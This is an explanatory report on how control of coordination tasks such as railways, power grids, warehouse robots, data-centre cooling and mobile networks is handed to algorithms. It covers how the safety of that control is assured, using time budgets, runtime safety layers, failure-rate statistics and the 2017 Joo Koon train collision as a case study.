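# AI and algorithmic control of critical coordination tasks, and how its safety is assured

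## What coordination control is and what handing it over means

Coordination control is the work of keeping many moving or interacting parts compatible with one another while they run, such as aircraft in one airspace, trains on one line, generators on one grid, or buy and sell orders in one market. People have traditionally done this work with signals, telephones and rule books. Algorithms now do a growing share of it, and in some places people only watch, or step in afterwards.

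Malone and Crowston (1994), in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, defined coordination as "managing dependencies between activities". They noted that activities with no dependencies between them need no coordination. Two activities may need the same limited resource, as when two trains are due at one platform. One may have to finish before the other can start, or both may have to happen at the same time. A coordination task is therefore one in which many parts must act compatibly, so that whether one part's action is safe depends on what the others do. This makes safety difficult to assure, because testing each part by itself does not show whether the whole is safe.

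### Two people in a corridor

Two people walk towards each other in a corridor. Each reasonably steps aside, but they step towards the same wall and are face to face again.

Kish (2016), in *Oscillations in two-person avoidance control*, modelled this with a two-lane corridor in which each walker changes lane after a fixed reaction delay if the other is still in the way. If the delays are equal, both walkers keep changing lanes together until they collide. If the delays differ, the walkers eventually get clear of each other, but the smaller the difference, the longer this takes. By Kish's formula, with the simulation's settings, a walker who reacts in 90 time steps gets clear of one who reacts in 100 after about two sidesteps. If the quicker walker reacts in 99 steps, it takes about 24. This result is a concern for anyone planning to put identical software in every vehicle.

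Choosing at random helps a little. In a version with three lanes, the walkers pick a side at random, half of all tries fail, and the probability of *n* failures in a row is 0.5ⁿ, or about 3% for five. Pedestrians can tolerate this, but *The Colliding Reciprocal Dance Problem* (Johnson, 2019) points out that the same pattern can be fatal for vehicles, because a heavy object cannot stop or turn immediately.

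People walking towards each other avoid collisions more reliably when they share a convention about which side to pass on than when each picks a side by chance. Pedestrians in Japan tend to pass on the left and those in continental Europe on the right, a difference that *A Microscopic "Social Norm" Model* reproduces mathematically. Either habit works if everyone in the corridor shares it, but if one walker keeps left and the other keeps right, they step towards the same wall. A simpler solution is for one of them to stop or say something. In the simulations of *NH-TTC* (2019), two robots moved jerkily from side to side when each tried to do all the avoiding itself, and their paths became smooth once a common rule split the effort between them. Much of the engineering in coordination control consists of providing a common rule, a message, or a party that gives way.

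### Kinds of controller

The controller is whatever issues the commands. It may be a person, but when it is not, "AI" is too loose a word for it. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies, covers the computers that run physical plant. Under its terminology, even ladder logic, the simple switching routines of factory machines, is a form of AI. The distinctions below matter because evidence that would satisfy an engineer about one kind of controller may be nearly useless for another.

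A fixed rule is an instruction, written by a person, to take a specific action under a specific condition, such as closing a valve when the pressure passes a set value. Engineers can read the rule, list the cases and check them, and sometimes prove that a dangerous output cannot occur.

An optimiser searches for the plan that scores best on a written objective within written limits. According to Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, railway traffic management relies heavily on such methods, although interest in learned methods is growing. The plan may be hard to predict from the code, but a separate program can check the finished plan against the limits. The limits may still not describe the real system properly, and the search may not finish in time.

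A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data or simulation. To assure the safety of software, aviation engineers normally start from what the whole system must do, break that down into requirements for each piece of software, and test each piece against its requirements. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, wrote in a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities that learned behaviour "may be difficult to describe fully" in this way. More of the evidence then has to come from the training data, from tests across the conditions in which the system will work, and from monitoring after release. Monitoring matters because a model can lose accuracy when the traffic or the plant changes, which engineers call drift.

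An AI agent built on a language model takes in goals and reports in ordinary language and acts through other software. Developers usually build randomness into language models, so the same input can produce different outputs, and passing a test once is weaker evidence about the next run. CISA and ASD's ACSC add that these models can produce plausible but false statements, and conclude that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plant. Models have improved a good deal since the agencies published this in December 2025, but better average performance does not by itself give an engineer a bound on the worst case, which safety decisions usually depend on.

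Many designs combine these kinds. In a common arrangement, an optimiser or a learned model proposes a command and a fixed rule checks it.

### Four degrees of handover

Handover means passing the decision, in whole or in part, from people to an algorithm. Researchers have been grading it since 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles. The GSAW (2020) conference slides list the levels. A person does everything at level 1. The computer acts if a person approves at level 5, acts and reports afterwards at level 7, acts but reports only if asked at level 8, and acts autonomously at level 10. Four degrees are enough to describe the cases here.

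| Degree | What the algorithm does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Proposes an action and waits | Decides every time |
| Veto | Acts unless someone stops it within a set time | Watches, and can block an action |
| Exceptions | Acts, and calls a person when it fails or meets a high-risk case | Answers the calls |
| Alone | Acts without calling anyone | Reads the logs; may have an off switch |

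Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a grid operator's control room. It belongs under advice because it shows the operators evidence for and against a range of options and leaves the choice to them. Closed-loop control, in which the algorithm measures, decides and acts without a person approving each action, begins at the veto degree.

The two highest degrees correspond closely to categories proposed for AI agents in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025). An "approver" hears from the agent only when it encounters a failure or a high-risk state, or needs approval. Feng and colleagues flag the problem of preventing "meaningless approvals" in this role. An "observer" can only read activity logs and use an emergency off switch. Regulators have begun to prepare for this end of the scale. The draft guidance that EASA released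 for comment in June 2026 extends to operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

The degree of handover is separate from the kind of controller. A fixed rule can shut down a reactor on its own, while a very capable language model may only advise. The degree can also vary within one system. On a railway, a dispatcher may reschedule trains with an algorithm's advice, while the brakes apply automatically.

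### The time budget

The time budget is the time between the first sign of danger and harm. A controller can prevent the harm only if

detection time + decision time + action time < time budget.

Several industries use this condition under different names. According to *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024), the automotive standard ISO 26262 requires the time to detect a fault plus the time to reach a safe state to be shorter than the "fault tolerant time interval". This interval starts when the fault occurs, so it includes any time before a sensor registers it. For power grids, *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) uses a "Last Time To Decide", the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect.

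Suppose that a person needs 10 seconds to respond to a danger that does harm in 2: 4 seconds to notice, 4 to decide and 2 to act. The person is 8 seconds late. Even a perfect alarm that removed the time to notice would leave the person 4 seconds late, and no plausible amount of training or improvement to the screens would close that gap. Suppose instead that an algorithm detects the danger in 0.2 seconds and decides in 0.1, and the brakes need 1.4 seconds. The total is 1.7 seconds, which is 0.3 seconds before the harm. Most of that total is braking, which a faster computer would not shorten. In the terms of Mussi and colleagues, the last time to decide comes 0.6 seconds after the first sign of danger. If two vehicles must first exchange messages to agree on who gives way, the exchange must also fit into those 0.6 seconds.

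The other remedy is to give the person more time. Wider spacing, lower speed or an earlier warning might turn the 2 seconds into 15, which is long enough for the person to respond.

Engineers take this condition seriously in chemical plants. In *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, Akintoye and Harrow (2016) estimated the time available to respond by dividing the distance between the alarm setting and the danger point by the speed at which the process moves, and checked the result in simulation. One compressor in their study had an alarm at 80°C and a limit of 120°C. Industry guidance recommends allowing an operator at least 20 to 30 minutes to answer a safety alarm, so the temperature could rise by no more than 2°C a minute. In the simulated failure it rose much faster. The other two hazards they reported, high pressure and low liquid level in a distillation column, also left far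 too little time, and they concluded that none of the three alarms could count as a layer of protection. But HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, does accept a person answering an alarm as part of a safety function in its guidance *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*. It credits the low-integrity class of such functions with cutting risk by a factor of up to ten.

The condition also changes how to read the four degrees of handover. If a danger leaves 2 seconds to act and the person holding a veto needs 10, the veto can't help, and the algorithm acts alone even if that person is officially supervising it. The same is true of a system that calls a person for exceptions, unless it can stay safe by itself until the person has understood the situation. The degree of handover therefore has to be judged separately for each danger. Even 10 seconds may be optimistic, since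 people who rely on automation can lose track of what it is doing.

### Planner, safety layer, fallback state, safety case

The planner is the part that computes a timetable, a dispatch of generators or a route, with the aim of good performance. It can be complicated, and it may be a learned model.

The safety layer is a simple, separately verified mechanism that blocks any dangerous command the planner issues. A runtime filter is a safety layer that checks each command from a learned controller during operation and alters or replaces the unsafe ones. Using a safety layer reduces how much must be proved about the planner itself. In automated driving, for example, a monitor can be responsible for detecting that the car is about to leave its safe bounds, which allows the main driving software to meet a less demanding integrity level, according to *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels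 of Automated Driving* (2019).

The layer's protection depends on how accurately it models the physics, though. Johnson simulated a driver holding full throttle towards a stationary cyclist, with an automatic collision-avoidance system as the only protection. The system assumed that the car could brake at 90% of its real peak, which should have left a margin. It intervened repeatedly, but the car still hit the cyclist. Assuming 80% prevented the collision, and so did a version that tightened the limits on the car's motion as the car approached the cyclist.

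The fallback state is the condition a system enters when it cannot continue, such as a parked car or a halted market. The system gives up its task to stay safe. This approach suits cars because they can usually reach a safe stop in far less time than their journey takes, whereas an aircraft in mid-flight cannot. Entering the fallback state also takes time, and *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) requires the switch from normal to fallback driving to finish before the fault becomes critical. In a coordination task, a stopped part may also block the others.

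A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. If the use or the environment changes, the argument may no longer hold. Specific regulations govern safety cases in some industries, including British offshore oil and gas.

### What "preferred" can mean

Someone who calls automatic control "preferred" for a task may be making any of four claims, and they need different evidence.

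The claim may be that the algorithm is faster. Speed is easy to measure, but it improves safety only when there is little time to act, and a wrong command issued quickly leaves less time to correct it.

An algorithm may be safer than human operators, but showing this takes a record of its performance. EASA accepts that some AI applications bring a demonstrable safety benefit, including improvements that conventional methods could not achieve. Often, however, the figures behind such a claim are assumptions. In 1978 the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, opened a file called *Item B-17* on whether certain emergency actions should be automatic. Its analysts assumed that trained operators under high stress fail about once in 100 demands and automatic controls about once in 10,000. They called their uncertainties very large and thought that a closer analysis might change their cost-benefit score by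 a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. In 2000 the regulator closed the file with no new requirement, on the grounds that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern.

Automatic control may simply be cheaper. CISA and ASD's ACSC list cost savings and efficiency among the benefits of AI in infrastructure, and these are legitimate reasons to want it. But they are not evidence of safety, and they give an operator a motive to accept weak evidence that the system is safe.

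The strongest claim is that an algorithm is the only feasible controller, because people cannot act fast enough or cannot keep track of so many parts. Air traffic is moving in that direction. Leyli-abadi and colleagues name the controllers' ability to monitor the airspace as the main limit on its capacity, with traffic projected to grow by 2% a year. But whether people can do the job depends on how much traffic they must handle. With wider spacing, the person who needs 10 seconds may be fast enough again, though throughput would fall, so anyone making the claim should state the traffic level at which it holds.

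## Which tasks have been handed over, and how far

Operators call their systems "autonomous" or "human-supervised", but neither label reliably indicates who controls the task in everyday operation. Assessors should establish this first, separately for each danger, and then look at test results.

### Five questions about control

The assessor puts these questions to the staff who run the system and checks their answers against its logs.

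1. Who issues the command? Trace a command back from the machine that carries it out to whatever chose it. If a person approves each proposal, count how often they have changed or rejected one. If they have accepted everything for months, the algorithm probably decides in practice.
2. How long does a person have to veto it? Measure from the moment the proposal appears on the screen to the last moment at which a veto still works, and compare this with how long staff take in drills.
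3. How many decisions does the system make per hour for each supervisor? Dividing 3,600 seconds by this number gives the most attention that each decision could get.
4. Could people still run the task by hand? Ask when they last did so, and with how much traffic.
5. Who can stop it? The answer should name a role, the switch or command that person would use, how long stopping takes and what fallback state follows. Sometimes only an outside supplier can do it.

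Automated controllers often issue too many commands for a person to approve each one. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a server room with 11 cooling units, each with a fan speed and a valve to set, and sensor readings every 2 to 5 minutes. If the controller changed all 22 settings at each reading, it would make 264 to 660 changes an hour, and a person would have 5 to 14 seconds to approve each one. T-Mobile's network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in January 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. At a minute each, one person would have needed 500 hours to review them. People can still set limits for such systems and check their results.

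The telecoms industry already has a detailed questionnaire on which tasks have been handed over. TM Forum, an industry association, divides the job of saving energy in a radio network into nine steps, from interpreting the goal to carrying out the chosen action, and asks who or what performs each. In *ANL Assessment and evidences of China Mobile Anhui* (2025), a provincial Chinese operator gave itself the most automated answer on all nine. The questionnaire does not cover how long a person has to intervene or whether staff could still do the job by hand. Fierce Network reports that TM Forum itself has found its evaluation tool too subjective.

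The assessor also needs to know whether the system is in normal service. A pilot project controls live equipment, but only at a few sites or for a limited time. An announcement may describe a system that has not yet controlled anything.

### The cases compared

The table shows the usual arrangement for each task, though some operators do it differently. The time budgets are approximate. Where two controllers share a task, its row covers both.

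| Task | Kind of controller | Degree of handover | Time budget | Manual fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains | Fixed rules for emergency braking; people, some with an optimiser, for rescheduling | Alone for braking; mostly advice for rescheduling | Seconds for braking; minutes to hours for rescheduling | Yes, at low speed and with fewer trains |
| Aircraft | Fixed rules or precomputed tables for collision avoidance; people for traffic control | Mostly advice, which pilots are expected to follow | Under a minute for collision avoidance; minutes for traffic control | Yes, with less traffic |
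| Satellites | Fixed rules and optimisers | Alone in the largest fleet; advice in many others | Hours to days | Yes for a few satellites; doubtful for thousands |
| Driverless taxis | Learned controller with rule-based checks | Exceptions | Seconds or less | The car stops and staff recover it |
| Power grids | Fixed rules for protection; optimisers for dispatch; people for overloaded lines | Alone for protection; mostly advice for overloads | Fractions of a second for protection; minutes for overloads | Partly; nobody can replace the protection |
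| Financial markets | Fixed rules, optimisers and learned models | Alone, within limits | Milliseconds to seconds | Trading halts; people can handle a small share of the volume |
| Cloud services | Fixed rules and optimisers; some AI agents | Exceptions | Seconds to minutes | Engineers can undo changes but can't run the service by hand |
| Air and missile defence | Mostly fixed rules | Advice, veto or alone, depending on the mode | Seconds to minutes | Only against a few targets |
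| Warehouse robots | Central planning software; learned traffic forecasts | Exceptions | Seconds | The floor stops |
| City traffic signals | Fixed timing plans or adaptive rules; a learned model proposes new timings in some cities | Advice for the learned model; alone for adaptive rules | Days or longer for a poor timing plan | Yes, in daily use |
| Data-centre cooling | Mostly hand-tuned rules; learned controllers at some sites | Alone, within limits | Minutes | Yes, by returning to the older controls |
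| Mobile phone networks | Fixed rules, optimisers and learned forecasts; some language models | Exceptions, for selected jobs | Minutes | Staff can restore the old settings but can't tune every cell |

Railways and grids automated their fastest protective actions with fixed rules long ago, but people still make many of the slower decisions. Mussi and colleagues report that air traffic supervisors alone decide when to split or merge sectors of airspace, and that grid engineers look for remedies by hand and check them in simulation. The EU project AI4REALNET is developing learned assistants and autonomous controllers for grids, railways and air traffic. It relies on simulated environments to validate them, according to CORDIS's *AI-based decision-making for critical systems operations*, so it is research rather than a handover.

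### Warehouse robots

Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, in a network of more than 300 sites. Some robots carry shelves of goods to workstations, and others carry parcels to the right chute. Central software assigns the jobs. A robot that stops in an aisle delays those behind it, and a few such delays can stop traffic on part of the floor. No team of people could direct this traffic by hand, but people do the repairs. Amazon says its advanced site in Shreveport, Louisiana, needs 30% more staff in maintenance and engineering roles.

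Amazon also introduced DeepFleet, a learned model of robot traffic, and said it would cut the fleet's travel time by 10%. It gave no method or baseline for this figure, so it is best treated as a company claim. The technical paper, *DeepFleet* (2025), evaluates forecasts of robot traffic. Amazon's researchers trained four designs on records of robot movements and had each predict the next 60 seconds on seven warehouse floors kept out of the training data. The best design's predicted paths were on average 8.7 metres from the real ones, after adjustment for differences in timing. Its estimate of the share of time lost to congestion was off by 3.4%, while the worst design's was off by 187%.

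This is good evidence that a model can predict congestion, but much weaker evidence that its forecasts can be used to control traffic, because robots that act on them will produce traffic unlike the traffic in the training data. The paper mentions adaptive routing only as a possible application.

Congestion among warehouse robots causes delays, but the danger to people depends on whether they work in the same space as the robots. Amazon says one of its robots, Proteus, can move safely among employees in open areas. Evidence for that claim has to come from how well the robot detects people and stops, which a better traffic plan would not improve.

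### City traffic signals

Green Light, a Google Research project, has much less authority. It uses Google Maps data to estimate how vehicles move through an intersection and recommends new signal timings, such as a longer green or closer coordination with the next set of lights. City engineers review each recommendation and decide whether to use it. As of summer 2025, more than 55 million vehicles a month crossed intersections that the project had helped retime, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*.

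Boston has adopted Project Green Light's recommendations at 114 intersections. With the traffic-data company INRIX, the city measured an average of 13.5% less delay and 20% fewer unnecessary stops at newly retimed intersections, according to its *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program*. It is less clear how much of this improvement is due to the AI. In Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*, the traffic researcher Henry Liu puts little weight even on the good results of his own tool in Birmingham, Michigan, because the town's old timings were based on outdated traffic counts. Any competent retiming might have helped. Boston's engineers retimed 81 signals by traditional methods in the same fiscal year, but the city's announcement does not compare the results of the two approaches.

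Boston's manual fallback still works well, since staff also make more than 1,000 real-time adjustments to traffic signals a month. A poor timing recommendation would mostly lengthen queues. In American signal cabinets, a separate conflict monitor sets the lights flashing if two conflicting directions show green, whatever the timing plan. Some cities handed over more control than this decades ago, to adaptive systems such as Sydney's SCATS, which use written rules to adjust timings to road-sensor readings without an engineer's approval.

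### Data-centre cooling

Most data centres still cool their server rooms with simple feedback controllers, which engineers tune by hand and set cautiously. Zhan and colleagues replaced such controllers with a single learned one that runs all the cooling units in a room. They trained it only on past operating records, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions earn the highest score. The score falls as the fans speed up and as the air near the servers gets too warm. The controller tended to slow the fans and open the cold-water valves slightly wider. Fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, so slowing a fan by 10% cuts its power use by about 27%.

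The team tested it during 2024 in two rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The operator let it control 4 cooling units, then 6, then all 10 or 11. At similar server loads, the cooling units used 14% to 21% less energy, relative to the servers' energy use, than under the old controllers. These figures exclude the plant that chills the water, which may have used a little more energy.

No temperature limit was exceeded in more than 2,000 hours, which is encouraging but still a short safety record. If violations came at random and at a steady rate, 2,000 hours without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one in 670 hours, or 13 a year. The score also penalises overheating but does not forbid it. On a test rig with 22 servers, two other learned controllers saved energy but let the air exceed the temperature limit.

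A runtime filter deals with this weakness more directly. *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency* (Benitez, 2026) describes one at Equinix, a company that runs data centres for other businesses. A learned controller adjusts the airflow without human approval, and a gateway blocks any command that would take the site outside its safe range. Equinix reports saving 900 MWh a year at a site in Frankfurt. It uses the system at several sites and is still evaluating a wider rollout.

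Meta is further along. It trained a controller in a simulator and tried it at one data centre, where it measured a 20% drop in supply-fan energy and a 4% drop in water use. It has since extended the approach to its air-cooled data centres, according to Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026). Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such percentages are not always comparable and may not predict what another site would save. For example, Google's 2016 figure of up to 40% was for cooling energy, while Meta's 20% is for fans.

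### Mobile phone networks

A mobile operator can save electricity by switching off some of its radio equipment when few people are using it. This is safe only if another cell covers the same area and stays on. China Mobile Anhui's system forecasts each cell's load for the next day in 15-minute steps, identifies which cells can cover for others, and sends out a switching plan. It switches cells back on early if traffic rises unexpectedly and can reverse the plan automatically. A language model turns the targets that staff set into proposed settings.

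The largest deployment here is China Telecom's. By the end of 2025, its platform managed more than 6 million base-station sectors, cutting daily 5G energy use by over 16% and saving more than a billion kWh a year, according to *China Telecom*, a case study by the mobile operators' trade body GSMA. These are the operator's own figures, and some are hard to reconcile. The case study credits AI with cutting emissions by over 16 million tonnes, more than the company emits in a year, but attributes only about 500,000 tonnes of that to the network platform.

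Smaller operators report a wide range of energy savings. Rakuten Mobile (2026) puts its saving at about 20% of radio network energy in live operation in Japan. In Denmark, TDC NET has used an Ericsson system in normal service since May 2024 and uses about 5% less energy per gigabyte, according to Converge Digest's *Ericsson and TDC NET Achieve Level 4 Autonomy Certification from TM Forum*.

TM Forum certified both systems at Level 4 on its scale from 0 to 5. At this level, people help set the goal, and the system monitors, analyzes, decides and acts. *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (Telecoms Tech News, 2026) points out that the certificate covers one job in one part of the network. Claims to work without human intervention usually apply only to the "standard" flow of work. An assessor should ask what falls outside that flow, how often it happens and who is on duty when it does. TeckNexus,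 a research firm that tracks 50 operators, found none that had removed the human reviewer from exceptions.

By June 2026 TM Forum had awarded 40 certificates to 17 operators, but whole networks are well behind. TM Forum places most operators between Levels 2 and 3, while the consultancy Accenture found 79% at Level 0 or 1, according to Fierce Network. The two findings are unlikely to both be right, and a likely reason for the gap is that the scale depends on subjective judgements.

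### What drives handover and what holds it back

The oldest handovers, such as emergency braking and grid protection, happened because these tasks must be done faster than people can react. In cooling and phone networks, staff often have minutes to respond, so speed matters much less and the number of parts matters more. Telecoms Tech News describes operators with millions of cells and more alarms in a day than control room staff can meaningfully read.

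Staff shortages also encourage operators to automate. Benitez writes that data-centre workers have no time to look at dashboards, however good the information on them. Cost is also a leading motive for telecoms operators. China Mobile reports that Level 4 operation cut the labour needed for back-office operations and maintenance by more than 30%. This saving has a safety drawback, because the staff an operator no longer needs may be the ones who could have run the network by hand.

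Lack of trust limits handover, and trust falls sharply as the algorithm gets closer to controlling equipment. In Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026), 71% of operators would let a suitably trained AI analyse sensor data or rank alarms. 31% would let it choose settings such as cooling temperatures within fixed limits, down from 35% a year earlier, and 16% would let it change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment. The survey did not specify the kind of AI, so some respondents may have been thinking of chatbots. Uptime attributes the low trust partly to a lack of public case studies, since the few operators with experience tend not to share their results.

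Evidence is also hard to produce. Zhan and colleagues note that a controller can hardly learn by trial and error on live servers, and that accurate simulators are costly to build. Mussi and colleagues report that reinforcement learning still has difficulty with large networks.

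## Trains: a verified safety layer beneath the traffic planner

Railways began separating safety from traffic planning in the nineteenth century, and other industries have since copied them. Fixed rules determine whether a train may move, while people, sometimes using an optimiser's recommendations, choose which train should go first. So far, machine learning has been used mainly in traffic planning.

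### How a train gets permission to move

Suppose a dispatcher wants a train to leave platform 2 for the main line. A signaller, or a program that follows the timetable, requests the route from the interlocking. This is the equipment that controls the signals and the points, the movable rails that steer a train from one track to another. The interlocking then works through fixed steps:

1. It checks that no other train holds a conflicting route.
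2. It checks that the track ahead is clear. In one common design, a weak current runs through the rails to a relay, and a train's wheels short-circuit it. A power cut or a broken wire also stops the current, so these faults make the track appear occupied.
3. It moves the points, confirms their position and locks them.
4. It gives the train permission to run as far as a stated place, by a signal or a message to the cab. Engineers call this permission a movement authority.
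5. It keeps the route locked until the train has passed.

If any check fails, the train gets no authority.

A driver could still run past the end of the authority, and automatic train protection exists to prevent this. A computer on the train continually calculates the highest speed from which the train can still stop in time:

v = √(2ad),

where *a* is the deceleration that the brakes can be relied on to deliver and *d* is the distance left. If *a* is 0.7 m/s², a train may travel at about 160 km/h when it has 1,400 metres left, but only 95 km/h when it has 500. Real systems also allow for slow brakes and errors in measuring position. If the train goes too fast, the computer applies the brakes without asking the driver.

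### Why a bad plan causes delay

If the planner sends two trains towards each other on a single track, the interlocking prevents a collision by locking the track for the first train and keeping the second out. If the planner has also left no free track where they could pass, both trains may wait until someone reverses one of them, making passengers late.

To rule out collisions, engineers therefore need only show that the safety layer responds correctly to every request, however absurd. This is why a railway can try a new planner, even a learned one, at fairly low risk. Runtime filters for learned controllers are based on the same reasoning.

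The pattern suits railways unusually well because trains move along fixed tracks, engineers know how well the trains brake, and stopping is usually safe. An exception is a train with a fire on board, which is in serious danger if it stops in a tunnel.

Protection also weakens when the equipment fails. After a signal fault, a German driver needs a formal order to continue, which signallers mostly dictate by telephone, according to Taskforce Zuverlässige Bahn (2026), a task force on the reliability of Germany's railways. In tests, sending the order digitally roughly halved a train's waiting time. While trains run on such orders, safety depends much more on people following procedures, so an assessor should examine this fallback as carefully as normal operation.

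### Driverless metros and the billion-hour target

Metro engineers use four main grades of automation. At grade 1, a driver controls the train under automatic protection. At grade 2, the train drives itself between stations, but a driver in the cab handles departure and emergencies. Grade 3 trains carry an attendant but no driver, and grade 4 trains can run with no staff on board. Conventional control software does the automated driving and doesn't need machine learning.

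At grade 4, nobody is in the cab to notice a person on the track or smoke in a tunnel, so operators use fences, platform doors, sensors and a control centre that can speak to passengers. The interlocking and train protection do the same job as on trains with drivers, but there is no driver to make up for a failure.

European railway standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. At level 4, the tolerable hazard rate, or highest acceptable rate of dangerous failures, is between one per billion hours and one per 100 million hours. Designers of train protection often aim for one per billion. A fleet of 1,000 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year runs 5 million hours in total. At one dangerous failure per billion hours, one function on those trains would fail dangerously about once in 200 years, compared with five times a year at one per million hours.

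### Why testing cannot establish the rate

If dangerous failures occur at random and at a steady rate λ per hour, the probability of *n* hours without one is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule used in the estimate for the data-centre cooling controller, a railway would need about 3 billion failure-free hours to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. That would take about 342,000 years with one unit, or 342 years with a thousand. A single failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

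Simulation can accumulate test hours faster. A thousand computers, each running at 100 times real speed, would reach 3 billion hours in about three and a half years. But they would test only the situations the simulator can generate, and the most worrying failures often arise in situations nobody thought to include.

Chua (2019), in *Causes for Joo Koon station, Hong Kong MTR incidents different*, wrote for Singapore's transport regulator that 86 metros had used versions of one supplier's signalling system. But no two systems of this type are identical, Chua noted, because suppliers customise the software for each metro. Hours of safe running in London are therefore only partial evidence that the system is safe in Singapore. A software update weakens the evidence in the same way, because the earlier hours were run on different software.

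Tests are still necessary because they find mistakes and can support more modest claims. For example, 100 units can accumulate 300,000 failure-free hours in about four months, which is enough to support a claimed rate of one failure per 100,000 hours.

### Proof, redundancy and independent assessment

Paris opened Line 14, the first driverless line of its Metro, in October 1998. Matra Transport, which supplied the train control system, developed the safety-critical software using the B method. In this method, engineers first state mathematically what the software must guarantee, for example that two trains are never authorized to occupy the same stretch of track. They then add detail in stages until they have working code, proving at each stage that the new version keeps the earlier guarantees.

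For Line 14 this meant proving nearly 28,000 statements. A program proved about 92% of them automatically, and engineers guided the proofs of the rest. Later testing found no errors in the proved software.

Unlike a test, a proof covers every sequence of inputs that the mathematical model allows. But the proof depends on the model being accurate. If the real brakes are weaker than those in the model, or the track map contains an error, software that has been proved correct can still issue a dangerous command.

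A proof of the software also doesn't prevent a processor from malfunctioning, so railway computers often run the same calculation on two or three processors and compare the results. If two processors disagree, the system stops the train.

Suppose each of two processors gives a dangerous output once in 100,000 hours, and comparing their outputs could take up to an hour to catch it. One of the two fails at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the other then has a 10⁻⁵ chance of failing within the same hour. Double failures therefore occur at a rate of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is five times better than the billion-hour target. Testing can support the failure rate assumed for each processor, so the pair can meet the target even though testing alone could never confirm that it does.

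This calculation assumes that the processors fail independently. If one in 1,000 of a processor's failures also affected its partner, the rate would be at least 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the target. Overheating in a shared cabinet could cause such a common-cause failure. So could a mistake in software that both processors run, which is why redundancy doesn't remove the need for proof.

The standards also require assessors who are independent of the design team. Their most valuable work is looking for hazards the designers left out and assumptions that may not hold on the actual line.

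### The collision at Joo Koon

On 15 November 2017, a train at Joo Koon station in Singapore moved forward under automatic control and hit a stationary train. The collision injured 37 people, according to *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (Khaw, 2018). Khaw attributed it to a software logic problem in the new signalling system, under failure conditions that arose from running two signalling systems on one line.

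The new system used radio messages to keep trains apart. It controlled trains on a recently opened extension and ran in the background on the rest of the line, which the old system still controlled. Trains switched between the two systems at Pioneer station. *Joo Koon Train Collision*, an account by the enthusiast site Land Transport Guru drawn from official press conferences, gives the sequence of events.

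That morning, a train left its depot with a fault that probably broke the connection between its two on-board computers. The new system then registered the six-car train as three cars long. A second protection should have restricted the train to 18 km/h, but the train lost this protection when it passed a track circuit that engineers had not yet modified for the new system. The old system controlled the train there, so it kept running normally, and the driver could not see the new system's instruments.

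At Pioneer the driver saw the fault and reported it. The control centre decided to empty the train at Joo Koon, the next station. While the platform doors were open, a further protection marked the whole platform as occupied, and the train behind stopped 36 metres away. That protection ended when the doors closed. The new system had the first train recorded as three cars long, so it treated the space where the last three cars stood as clear. The second train moved off and hit them at about 16 km/h.

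The driver of the second train had an emergency stop button. If the train accelerated evenly, it crashed about 16 seconds after it began to move, and for part of that time the driver had no obvious reason to think the start was abnormal. In *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*, Khaw (2018) said that the driver could not brake in time. He also said that neither the drivers nor the control centre knew that a train could lose its protection, and that the supplier, Thales, had not anticipated the sequence of failures.

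The safety layer, not a timetable decision, caused this collision. It had the wrong length for a train and had dropped the protections that would have covered the error. An assessor of a similar changeover should ask what data each system needs about a train when it takes over, and whether it stops the train if that data is missing or doubtful. Proving each system safe on its own might not cover either question.

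Thales corrected the software and set up a simulation laboratory in Singapore. The authorities separated the two systems until the whole line was running on the new one in May 2018. This inconvenienced passengers but removed the boundary.

### Rescheduling with AI

When a train breaks down, dispatchers must decide which trains wait, change track or take another route. Mussi and colleagues note that dispatchers often have only minutes to make these decisions in an emergency, and that a local change can affect traffic across the network. The number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of trains, which makes the problem attractive to AI researchers.

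Many of them use Flatland, a simulator in which trains move across a grid. *Flatland Competition 2020* (Mitrovski, Sartoretti and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest to reschedule trains in the simulator after disruptions such as breakdowns. Flatland in effect assumes a perfect safety layer, because only one train can occupy a cell, so a bad decision leads to deadlock and never to a collision.

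*Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues, 2026), funded by the AI4REALNET project, trained one model to decide when each train should depart and another to choose its route. Both learned by imitating successful plans from a slower search program. In the hardest test, with 80 trains, about half arrived and no more than 5% became deadlocked. Nearly twice as many trains arrived as with the other methods tested. Most of the remaining trains never left, because the departure model held them back until too little time remained.

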